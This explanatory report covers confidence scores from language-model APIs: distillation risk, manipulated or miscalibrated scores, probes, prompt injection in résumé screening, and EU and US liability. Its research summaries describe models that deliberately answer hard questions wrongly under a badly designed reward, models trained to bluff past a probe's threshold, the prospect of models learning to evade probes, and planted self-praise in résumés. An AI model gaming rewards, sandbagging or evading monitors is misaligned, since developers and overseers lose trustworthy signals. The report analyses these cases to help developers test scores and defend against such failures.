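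Some critics think the threat from distillation is overstated. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation can greatly improve a skill for which a company has no training process of its own, but helps much less elsewhere. It describes most distillation as fairly benign, such as using a model to clean up existing data. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were only about 1% of the total Anthropic reported in February, and DeepSeek could hardly have built a leading model from those alone.

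The US agencies take the opposite view and call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. But the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out. Counts of exchanges and tokens establish that large campaigns took place, but not how much those campaigns improved the resulting models.

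### Why more bits don't always mean more help

One way to compare disclosures is by the maximum amount of information each could carry. With 20 logprobs per token, stored at 32 bits each, a 300-token answer comes with 300 × 20 × 32 = 192,000 bits. A score with ten levels carries at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. The text lies in between:

| Returned for a 300-token answer | Upper limit |
|---|---|
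| One score with ten levels | 3.3 bits |
| The text, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens | About 5,000 bits |
| 20 logprobs per token | 192,000 bits |

The last figure counts only the numbers, not the names of the alternative tokens. It is also too high for a model that stores its logits in 16 bits, because converting them to 32-bit logprobs adds hardly any information.

An upper limit on information doesn't show how much of it helps a student learn. A file of random numbers can hold 192,000 bits, but a student would learn nothing from it. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, the student trained on full distributions closed 99% of the measured gap to the teacher's probabilities but recovered only 56% of the teacher's improvement in mathematics. The worked solutions contained far fewer bits but were far more useful because they showed the steps.

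*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) uses a narrower measure, $I(X;Z \mid Y)$, the information that the logits $Z$ give about the input $X$ beyond what the correct label $Y$ gives. It proposes transforming the logits before the API returns them, to make them less useful for training a student model. But developers would have little reason to want the altered logits if they no longer predicted errors.

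A single score can also be more useful to a copier than its size suggests. If a student model writes eight solutions to a problem and a stronger model scores each one, the copier can train the student to write more like the highest-scoring solution. A million such scores contain about 3.3 million bits, roughly as many as the logprobs for 17 answers, but they cover a million of the student's own attempts. *SODA* (2026) describes an existing method that trains a student on one score per response, although those scores come from a model the copier has trained.

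Copiers can already get such grades as text. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, using it as a reward model to supply the scores for reinforcement learning. A provider's confidence score would give copiers more than this only if customers could apply it to their own drafts, for example by asking the model whether a draft is correct and reading its confidence in the verdict. Even then, a probe's score might be a poor reward, because in Xi and colleagues' tests, probes were much better at identifying hard questions than at telling right from wrong answers to the same question.

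A copier could also use the scores to discard the teacher's doubtful answers before training on the rest. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, a probe could have selected 62% of the answers, of which 95% were correct, compared with 81% of all the answers. But removing wrong answers may not help much, since Jiang's student model did almost as well on mathematics, and no worse on programming, when 30% of its training answers were deliberately wrong.

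## Could the scores be manipulated or lose their meaning?

Yes, a provider can make an uninformative score look well calibrated, and training can raise scores without making answers more accurate. Outsiders can also plant text that changes a score, and developers can misuse a reliable one. Developers who grade a sample of the answers they receive can detect an uninformative score and much of the damage from training. Ordinary testing is much less likely to reveal planted text.

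### Perfect calibration without information

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and the provider returns a score of 0.8 with every answer. Like the invented Score A in the first section, this constant has a calibration error of zero but can't help a developer decide which answers to review. Its Brier score is

$$0.8 \times (1-0.8)^2 + 0.2 \times (0-0.8)^2 = 0.16$$

The Brier score is harder to manipulate than calibration error because it is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the provider reports $c$, the expected Brier score is

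$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The provider controls only the first term, which is lowest when $c = p$. The expected absolute error, by contrast, is $p(1-c) + (1-p)c$, which is lowest at $c = 1$ whenever $p$ is above one half. A provider judged on absolute error would therefore do best to claim certainty about an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

The Brier score also penalises a provider for reporting its average accuracy for every answer when it knows that some answers are more likely to be right than others. Suppose 60% of the answers have a 95% chance of being right and the rest have a 57.5% chance, so overall accuracy is 80%. Reporting those probabilities would give an expected Brier score of 0.126, compared with 0.16 for reporting 80% every time.

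Calibration error can reward misreported scores. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) considers cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 10,000 such answers in 100 bins, honest scores would have a measured error of about 0.03, because each bin holds only about 100 answers and the share correct varies by chance. Giving every answer a score of 0.5 puts them all in one bin and lowers the measured error to about 0.003. Lu and colleagues show that squaring each bin's total error, instead of taking its absolute value, removes the incentive to misreport.

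A provider that learns which answers were right as it goes along could even make up for bad luck by misreporting later scores. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes this strategy for forecasters in general. Suppose a provider scores 100 answers at 0.5 and only 45 turn out to be right. If it then gives 0.5 to ten answers that it knows are right, 55 out of 110 are correct and the calibration looks perfect.

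### What a buyer should ask to see

Results from Alves and Vermeersch show how badly calibration error can mislead a buyer. The third row is an off-the-shelf model built to return a probability for a decision:

| Score | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy for every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% |
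| Off-the-shelf decision model | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 15.4% |
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 62.1% |

The probe is by far the most useful score, but it has the highest calibration error. A buyer who chose the score with the lowest error would get the constant. Before rescaling, the Brier score doesn't identify the probe as the best either, because the probe's poor calibration cancels out its better discrimination. A buyer should therefore ask for ROC-AUC and for coverage at the accuracy the product needs, both measured on answers that the provider did not use to fit the score or choose the threshold.

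The buyer should also ask for separate results for each task. Suppose a provider combines results from two equally large tasks, and the model is right 95% of the time on one and 50% on the other. A score that only identifies which task an answer came from would have a ROC-AUC of 0.78 on the combined results but 0.5 on each task, so it would be useless to a developer whose product performs only one of them.

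### When training rewards confidence

In the earlier example, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time. A model that gives each answer as often as it is right has an accuracy of 52%. Training that rewards high token probabilities teaches the model to always answer A, which raises its accuracy to 60%. On questions where the model's preferred answer is usually wrong, the same training lowers accuracy.

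This could explain why studies of such training seem to disagree. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports better results on mathematics and science tests after rewarding only confidence, but warns that the method can fail badly when a model is confidently wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy rose at first and later fell with every reward it tested that was based on the model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers. The timing of the decline depended mainly on the original model, and training on small datasets avoided it.

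In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write programs, using a different measure of confidence as the reward in each of four runs. The best run reached 16.6% accuracy after 30 steps, but all four later stalled or declined, and one had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Training that rewarded correct programs reached 15.4% at step 100.

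By then, the models rewarded for confidence had cut their replies from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. Shorter replies had higher confidence scores, however hard the problem was. Scores had risen for both correct and incorrect programs, and the gap between the two groups' scores had narrowed, making them less useful for finding errors.

Rewarding calibration can also backfire. If the only reward is a good Brier score for stated confidence, a model can earn full marks by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer can prevent this. For an honest model with a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is then

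$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

which always increases with $p$. If the Brier penalty counts double, however, the expected reward is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. The model then does better by answering hard questions wrongly on purpose.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, observed this in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. These are its accuracies on questions about a set of documents, some of which they had removed:

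| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

The double penalty did almost no harm on one mathematics dataset but reduced accuracy to about zero on another. The third reward kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training, and it also produced well-calibrated scores on the mathematics dataset where Tan and colleagues plotted calibration. A provider can therefore train a model to give calibrated confidence scores, but it has to check accuracy too.

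### Probes that survived training

In one experiment, probes stayed useful even though training had optimised against them. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct claims that a probe had flagged as invented. Part of the reward came from other probes that scored each attempt. These probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could influence their scores only through the text it wrote.

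The complete system, which also used the probes to choose the best of 32 attempts, reduced hallucinations by 58%. The model made about as many factual claims as before, so the reduction did not come from making fewer claims. After training, the probes were equally good at choosing corrections whether they ran on the frozen copy or the trained model. Prasad and colleagues caution that longer training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

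Training a model can make a probe's threshold unreliable even if the probe still ranks cases well. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, had a model decide whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. They deliberately rewarded it for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, and in some runs it learned to give that answer almost every time. In ten of these models, a probe fitted before this training still separated statements that followed from those that did not, with a ROC-AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its scores had shifted so far that the old threshold misclassified 55% to 98% of the statements that did not follow.

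A product that used this probe to check the model's answers would have missed most of the bluffs at the old threshold. Newly graded cases would have shown where to set a new one. The old threshold stopped working even though the training did not target the probe, so a provider has to retest its scores after any substantial training, even if it never uses them as a reward.

The simplest safeguard is to fit the score after training and keep it out of the reward. If the provider uses a probe in training, it can run the probe on a frozen copy of the model and test the result with a separate grader. Developers who fine-tune a model need to repeat the tests. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found that fine-tuning made scores worse at identifying correct answers in 35 of 72 cases on a question-answering task.

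### Text planted by third parties

Many products give the model text that someone else wrote, such as web pages, customer emails or job applications. This text can change both the answer and the confidence score. In Kadavath and colleagues' rodeo example, a relevant Wikipedia article sharply raised the score. A false article planted in a search index might have a similar effect, because it would also give the model an answer to copy.

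Attacks can also lower scores. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) found that small changes to a prompt could reduce average stated confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answer. Most of the defences it tested were ineffective or made matters worse. The paper mainly tested older models, and its attacks aimed to lower confidence, so the results don't show how easily someone could get a wrong answer past a confidence threshold. But false alarms are also harmful, because they can overwhelm reviewers or make a product refuse valid requests.

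Research on automated hiring is closer to the case of someone trying to raise their score, although it measures ratings and rankings instead of confidence. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a sentence of self-praise to one of ten equally qualified résumés. That résumé rose an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 0.6 with GPT-4o mini. A direct instruction to the model worked better on GPT-4o mini, raising the résumé 2.4 places. The advantage shrank as more applicants used the same trick, since they couldn't all move up.

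Absolute scores have no such limit. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared two résumés from candidates without relevant experience, one stuffed with finance keywords. A version of Grok rated the stuffed résumé 92 out of 100 and the other 15, while the tested versions of ChatGPT and Gemini rated both low. Honest applicants can be affected too. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found that six open-model set-ups made unstable decisions when the same qualifications appeared in a different wording or layout.

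Baxi and colleagues suggest relying less on applicants' self-promotional text and checking cases near the threshold more closely. Those closer checks would miss a résumé whose score jumps from 15 to 92, so reviewers also need to check some high-scoring cases at random. Developers should avoid showing exact scores to the people who submit documents, because Obadinma and Zhu used the scores as feedback to improve their attacks.

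Developers can also test their own products with planted text, using a method described in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025). The tester picks questions that the model consistently answers correctly, adds an invented passage that points to a wrong answer, and measures how the model's uncertainty changes. If the model adopts the wrong answer and its confidence score stays high, the developer should not use that score to decide whether to trust retrieved documents.

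### How developers can misuse a good score

A developer may choose a threshold that keeps review costs low while customers bear the cost of errors. With a $4 review and a $100 error, the rule from the section on products gives a threshold of 0.96. If the customer bears $90 of that loss, a developer who counts only the remaining $10 would set the threshold at 0.60. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, the product would then release answers with up to a 40% chance of being wrong. Customers can protect themselves by asking for the error rate among unreviewed answers and helping to choose the threshold.

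Displaying a score as a guarantee is another misuse. Alves and Vermeersch point out that their accuracy targets are averages that don't guarantee any individual answer, and that performance may differ between groups of people. Suppose a product accepts 900 answers in English and 100 in other languages, and 95% of the 1,000 are right. If 97% of the English answers are right, only 77% of the others are. A "95% accurate" label would mislead people who read the answers in other languages. The developer should report results for each group and say what data they come from.

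Developers can also mislead themselves by choosing a threshold on the same answers they use to report its accuracy. Suppose a developer tries 20 filters that each accept a different set of 100 answers, and none actually improves on the model's 90% accuracy. The best of the 20 will typically appear about 95% accurate by chance. This is how one of Alves and Vermeersch's text classifiers could have nearly twice the intended error rate on other answers. Developers can avoid this by choosing the score and threshold on one set of answers and reporting the accuracy on another.

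### Can customers catch a bad score?

The risk of manipulation is a weak reason to withhold scores, because people outside the provider can't check scores they never see. Without scores, many developers will rely on the model's stated confidence, which training and planted text can also distort.

Developers can tell almost immediately if a score never changes. To check an accuracy target, they need more graded answers. If 95% of 400 accepted answers are correct, the margin of error is about two percentage points. A provider can tune its score to a public benchmark, but it can't easily tune it to a developer's private cases. Developers who rerun those cases after each model update would also detect the kind of shift that Bottman and Oblomkov found.

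Planted text is much harder to catch this way. If it affects one request in 1,000, a random sample of 400 has a 33% chance of including at least one affected request. If the sample does include one, that error would be hard to distinguish from the 20 or so ordinary errors. Developers therefore need attack tests as well as routine grading.

Developers without graded answers can't do any of these checks, except for noticing a constant score. They have to rely on the provider's published results, and a misleading score could leave them worse off than no score if they skip reviews because of it.

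## Who is responsible when a confidence score is wrong or ignored?

The organisation that acts on a wrong answer is usually the first to face a claim, whether or not the answer came with a confidence score. A score can shift some of the blame, because it changes what an injured person can prove about each company. Neither EU nor US law requires providers to return a score with each answer. No court appears to have ruled on a language model's confidence score, so lawyers must reason from rules and cases about other products.

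### How a score shifts blame

Suppose a provider returns a wrong answer with a confidence score of 0.55, and the developer's software acts on it without a check. The score in the developer's log is evidence that the developer was warned, which makes it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the error. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer not to request scores unless it plans to use them.

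A confidence score is a statement by the provider. If answers scored 0.97 are right only 85% of the time, a developer who relied on the scores can claim that the provider misled it. A lawyer might therefore advise a provider not to offer scores at all.

But a provider that stays silent takes a risk too, if it could have warned its customers cheaply. US courts often assess negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of harm $P$ times the loss $L$:

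$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose an office makes 1,000 benefits decisions. Computing confidence scores for them costs $10, and reviewing the 200 lowest-scoring answers at $4 each costs $800. If the reviews prevent ten wrongful refusals that would each cost claimants $3,000, a precaution costing $810 avoids $30,000 of harm. The same reviews would be a waste of money in an app that recommends films, and a provider often doesn't know which of these products its customer is building. The provider's burden also includes any help the scores give competitors.

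Providers can't defend withholding confidence scores just by showing that their rivals withhold them too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held tug owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, which would have picked up the weather warnings, even though the industry had no general practice of fitting them. A court might treat confidence scores differently from weather reports, though, because some scores contain almost no information about whether an answer is right.

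### The Rekognition dispute

The closest precedent is Amazon's face-matching software, Rekognition. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, used it to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. Snow (2018) reported for the ACLU that the software falsely matched 28 members. People of colour made up 39% of the false matches but 20% of Congress (Connecticut Public, 2018).

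The ACLU had left the threshold at its default of 80%. The Washington Times (2018) noted that this was a similarity score between two photos, which is not the same as the probability that they show the same person. The test involved about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members matched one arrest photo, the software made about two false matches per million comparisons, but it linked 5% of all members to someone else's arrest. A customer could hardly have guessed either figure from the 80% threshold.

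Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. A spokesperson said that 80% was fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that Amazon advised police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). The day after the ACLU published, Matt Wood, who ran Amazon's deep learning business, recommended 99% for public safety in AWS's blog post *Thoughts On Machine Learning Accuracy*. Wood added that Amazon's documentation already recommended this, as BGR's *Amazon's Response To Its Mugshot AI Labeling Congressmen As Criminals* (2018) reported. Amazon reran the test at 99% on a larger set of photos and found no false matches. Within two days, Amazon had named two different minimums for police, and its software still defaulted to 80%.

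The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then Amazon's best-known police customer, said in early 2019 that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. According to Gizmodo Australia, Amazon responded that police who did not follow its advice to use a 99% threshold were not using the software irresponsibly. This response undercut Amazon's criticism of the ACLU. Wood had also suggested that the government could set the confidence level for police, which would have taken the decision away from both Amazon and its customers.

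The ACLU announced that, on the day of its report, two members of Congress wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to demand a meeting. In June 2020, Amazon suspended police use of the face-matching feature for a year, and in 2021 it extended the suspension indefinitely. The ACLU's test led to no arrests, so it gave no court a reason to decide whether the default or the documentation mattered more.

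The dispute suggests that documentation won't fully protect a provider from blame for its default setting, because inattentive customers get the default. Model providers don't set a default threshold for logprobs, but they publish examples, and a customer in trouble could defend itself to Google by citing the 90% threshold in the company's Gemini tutorial.

### EU product liability

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It explicitly covers software, and it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from "after 9 December"). The older directive, which doesn't mention software, still applies to a model already on sale by then, unless a substantial modification makes the model a new product.

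The recitals of the Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) help courts interpret the new directive. They count software as a product even if customers reach it through the cloud, and companies providing AI systems as manufacturers, but they do not count information as a product. The EU's top court took the same view of information in 2021, when it ruled that a reader injured by following advice in an Austrian newspaper could not claim that the newspaper was a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes.

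The directive doesn't settle how to treat a wrong score. A provider could argue that it is like the wrong number in the newspaper. The claimant could answer that the score comes from running software, which, according to the recitals, can cause damage through its execution.

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used solely for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or financial loss on its own. Many mistakes by language models, such as wrongly refusing a loan, therefore fall outside the directive, although the injured person may have a claim under national law.

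A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Several details of this test matter for confidence scores:

- If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider whether it failed at that purpose. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. A score that a provider markets as a way of catching errors fits this description better than a list of logprobs does.
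- A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. A model without scores is therefore not defective just because a rival or a later version has them.
- A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer can't release dangerous answers and rely on the "0.55" printed beside them.

If a model built into a developer's product makes that product defective, an injured person can claim full compensation from either the developer or the model's provider. The provider is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or the developer's instructions. A provider that returned an accurate confidence score of 0.55 would presumably argue that the developer's threshold was the design fault. Neither company can reduce what it owes the injured person by blaming a third party, such as a careless reviewer, or by relying on its contract. The two companies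 can still dispute which of them ultimately pays.

The rules on evidence may matter most to providers that compute scores internally. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. That evidence can include scores the company withheld from customers. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Under the recitals, companies may even have to create new documents by compiling or classifying available evidence. It is unclear whether a court could make a provider rerun a model to produce a score it had never calculated.

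### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act sets duties that regulators enforce, and its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets public benefits. Its vocabulary differs from the terms used here: it calls the developer of such a system its "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules:

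| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 15 | Developers of high-risk systems must declare accuracy and help users interpret the output | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 25 | Developers and their suppliers must agree in writing on information and technical access | Same dates |
| Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them | Same dates |
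| Article 53 and Annex XII | Model providers must give developers documentation | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models released before then |

High-risk systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

None of these articles requires a score for each answer. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include its expected accuracy and, where applicable, information that helps users interpret its output. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* likewise requires the instructions to declare accuracy levels and metrics. A developer could comply by stating that the system is 95% accurate, but a caseworker still wouldn't know which 5% of answers are wrong. A confidence score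 would be one way to help users interpret output, but the text doesn't prescribe a method.

Providers owe developers even less detail. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires documentation that gives developers a good understanding of a model's capabilities and limitations, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The minimum contents, listed in the Commission's *Annex XII*, include the architecture and the number of parameters, but not an accuracy figure or a confidence score.

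Article 25 gives developers the best argument for access to scores. The European Commission's *Article 25* now requires a written agreement between the developer of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI model for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities and technical access the developer needs to comply, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Digital Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies covered and made breaches punishable by fines. In March 2026, Bertuzzi had reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that Parliament's negotiators wanted the cooperation duties to cover providers of general-purpose models.

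A developer could say that it can't provide effective human oversight without knowing which answers are doubtful. The provider could reply that internal signals aren't necessary because the developer can estimate confidence from text. The article has no rule for resolving this dispute. It explicitly protects trade secrets in two other situations, including when a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, but not in these supply agreements. Providers can probably still rely on general trade secret law.

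If a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. Once the high-risk rules apply, a developer whose instructions omit the accuracy figures could therefore face this presumption in a personal injury claim.

### The US position

In the United States, liability for defective products is mainly a matter of state law, and contracts allocate much of the risk between companies. In their business terms in force in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not promise accurate output. They made customers responsible for checking it and limited what customers could recover, often to the fees paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a developer that had paid $20,000 in fees over that year and owed an injured person $500,000 could recover at most $20,000 from the provider.

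If a provider's contract promised that scores were accurate to within two percentage points, a court might enforce that specific promise despite a general disclaimer that the service is supplied "as is". The provider's terms also don't bind an injured person who never agreed to them.

Someone suing over a confidence score under product liability law would first have to show that the law applies. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But US courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, because pilots use them as technical instruments. A confidence score resembles a chart, since software or a reviewer uses it to decide what to do next. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of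 the chatbot app Character.AI proceed, along with a claim against Google as a component supplier. The judge had to assume that the allegations were true, so the ruling didn't establish that either company was liable.

Four established doctrines would then shape a case about confidence scores. State courts apply them differently, and their application to scores is inference:

| Doctrine | General rule | Possible effect on scores |
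|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn | A seller is liable if a reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Helps a claimant if the provider had an informative score and withheld it |
| Component supplier | The maker of a sound component isn't liable for a bad product unless it substantially helped to design the product | Protects a provider that sells a general model, less so one that helps choose the threshold |
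| Sophisticated user or intermediary | A supplier need not repeat what an expert buyer already knows, and can often rely on that buyer to warn others | Protects a provider that documents its scores, but a buyer can't know what the provider keeps secret |
| Negligent misrepresentation | A company that carelessly gives false information can be liable to those who reasonably rely on it, and for physical harm also to others it puts at risk | Applies to a score that the provider should have known was too high |

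A provider can more easily keep the component-supplier defence if it stays out of the customer's product, but the sophisticated-user defence works better if the provider tells the customer a lot. Publishing scores with test results and letting the developer set the threshold would be compatible with both defences.

Two Senate bills from 2025 would change AI companies' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and allow claims for defective design and failure to warn. It would also restrict contract terms that limit this liability. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June, would give AI companies conditional immunity when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, if the companies publish information about how the systems work and where they fail. Neither bill focuses on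 confidence scores. Each will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by the end of its term on 3 January 2027.

### A wrong decision about benefits

Suppose a benefits office uses software that a developer built on a provider's model. The model reads a disability claimant's medical file and answers that the claimant no longer qualifies. It gives the answer a confidence score of 0.55, which the software displays. A caseworker stops the payments anyway. The answer was wrong, and over three months the claimant loses $3,000, runs out of medicine and ends up in hospital.

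These are the most likely targets of a claim, assuming that both the new EU directive and the high-risk rules apply. The rankings are inference, not settled law:

| Facts | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.55 displayed and ignored | Office and developer | Office, if the law allows damages against it, and developer |
| Provider offers no score | Office and developer, with a weak claim against the provider | The same, with a stronger claim against the provider for failure to warn |
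| Score available, but the developer didn't request it | Developer and office | Developer and office |
| Score of 0.97, and the answer is wrong | Developer, and the provider if such scores are often wrong | Provider if such scores are often wrong, and developer if the case needed review anyway |

Under the EU's AI Act, the office's system is high-risk because it evaluates eligibility for public benefits. According to examples from the European Commission, a tool that only decided which caseworker should handle the file would not be high-risk. Article 26 of the Act requires the office to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and a caseworker who doesn't know what 0.55 means may not meet that standard. Claims against the office depend mostly on national law and on data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions.

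The new directive doesn't cover the $3,000 by itself, because it is a purely financial loss. It can cover the injury that put the claimant in hospital if a defect in the software caused it. The developer can't reduce its liability by blaming the caseworker. It could argue that software with a clear warning is safe enough, but experiments show that people often use confidence scores badly, so a court may find the caseworker's mistake foreseeable.

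In the US, the Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before the government stops their payments. Some claimants can also obtain damages, but governments are immune from many lawsuits. Michigan's highest court allowed claims for damages in 2022, after the state's automated system had wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud. A claim against the developer would probably be for negligence, with the logged score of 0.55 as the main evidence. The provider would have a good defence, since its score correctly indicated doubt.

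If the provider offers no score, the developer gets no warning but still has a duty to test the product. An EU court would be unlikely to find the model defective for this reason alone. In the US, the claimant could argue that a probe would have been a cheap precaution. The provider's best answer would be to point out that probes lose accuracy on unfamiliar material, so the claimant would have to show that a score would have flagged this particular file.

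The provider is in its strongest position when the developer could have requested a score but didn't. Amazon would have been in that position if its default had matched its advice. But a court should consider what the developer would have had to give up to get the score. If getting logprobs means switching off reasoning, as with OpenAI's recent models, a developer may reasonably prefer better answers without scores.

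The last case, a score of 0.97 on a wrong answer, doesn't prove that the provider did anything wrong, because even a perfectly calibrated 0.97 allows for some errors. The claimant would need records of many similar cases, which the EU's disclosure rules could help them obtain. Among 200 graded answers with that score, about 6 should be wrong. If 30 were wrong, the score would look defective or misleading, and the provider's own test results might show that it knew about the problem.

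A reliable confidence score of 0.97 wouldn't necessarily clear the developer of responsibility either. If a review costs $4 and a wrong answer costs $3,000, not counting the hospital bill, reviewing a case is worthwhile unless the answer has at least a 99.87% chance of being right.

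## What could a provider disclose short of full probabilities?

A provider could return one confidence score per answer, in as few as four levels, and still give developers most of what they need to decide which answers to review. This would reveal far less about the model than 20 logprobs per token. Adding noise to logprobs is a worse compromise, because noise strong enough to stop people from copying the model also makes the output much less accurate. Researchers who study the models need more than a score, and a provider could give them the additional information separately.

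### Logprobs for every token or only for the answer

Top-k logprobs take almost no extra computation, but they make responses much larger. A 300-token answer with 20 alternatives per token comes with 6,000 logprobs. At about 60 characters each, including labels, they would add some 360 kilobytes to about one kilobyte of text. In return, developers can calculate whatever score they like and check it themselves.

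Shortening the list of probabilities doesn't reliably stop copying. Nie and colleagues repeated their distillation test with a teacher fine-tuned to write Python programs. The student recovered 46% of the teacher's improvement when trained on top-k probabilities and 44% when trained on full distributions, so truncation gave no protection in this test. In their mathematics test, adding logits to the teacher's worked solutions raised the student's accuracy from 43.0% to 45.7%. The teacher scored 44.6%, so the student had nearly matched it with the solutions alone, which left little room for the logits to help.

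Most developers don't need probabilities for the whole reply. A provider could let them mark one field, such as the category in a structured output, and return logprobs only for that field. At 20 logprobs per token, a two-token category in a 300-token reply would need 40 logprobs instead of 6,000. Alves and Vermeersch got a much better score from the answer's tokens than from the whole reply, so these developers would lose little. The provider would have to limit the field's length, or someone trying to copy the model could mark the entire reply.

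The field should also come before any explanation, since token probabilities reveal little about an answer the model has already reasoned its way to. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) encountered this problem with models that judged evidence and had to write their reasoning before the verdict. Putting the verdict first would avoid this, but the model would have to decide without first writing out its reasoning.

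Asking again in the same conversation causes a similar problem. *The Cost of Reasoning* reports a small experiment in which the probability of a model's first answer was informative, but rose close to 1 after one more round of reasoning with that answer still in the conversation.

For reasoning models, a provider could calculate a score from the hidden reasoning and return only the score. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes such a score, which doesn't use the final answer's tokens. The provider would have to show that its score measures more than the length of the reasoning. Mallappa found one signal that length did not explain: confidence fluctuated more rapidly from token to token in wrong attempts. This signal was too weak to improve a vote among attempts.

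### Rounding and noise

The evidence on rounding is old and comes from models simpler than language models. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) found that rounding class probabilities to four or five decimal places did not hinder copying, but that rounding to three or four places severely undermined the copying of some decision trees. The attack on those trees used exact scores to tell branches apart, a technique with no direct counterpart in a language model.

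Rounding can also remove information a developer needs. If a post-trained model tends to give right answers a probability of 0.99999 and wrong ones 0.999, both become 1.00 at two decimals. A provider could instead round the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which are 11.5 and 6.9 in this example and still differ when rounded to whole numbers.

Noise matters most for scores near a threshold. Suppose a label has a probability of 0.90 and the only other label has 0.10. If the provider adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each logit, the reported probability for the first label will fall between 0.82 and 0.95 about two thirds of the time. A developer with a threshold of 0.90 would accept this answer only half the time.

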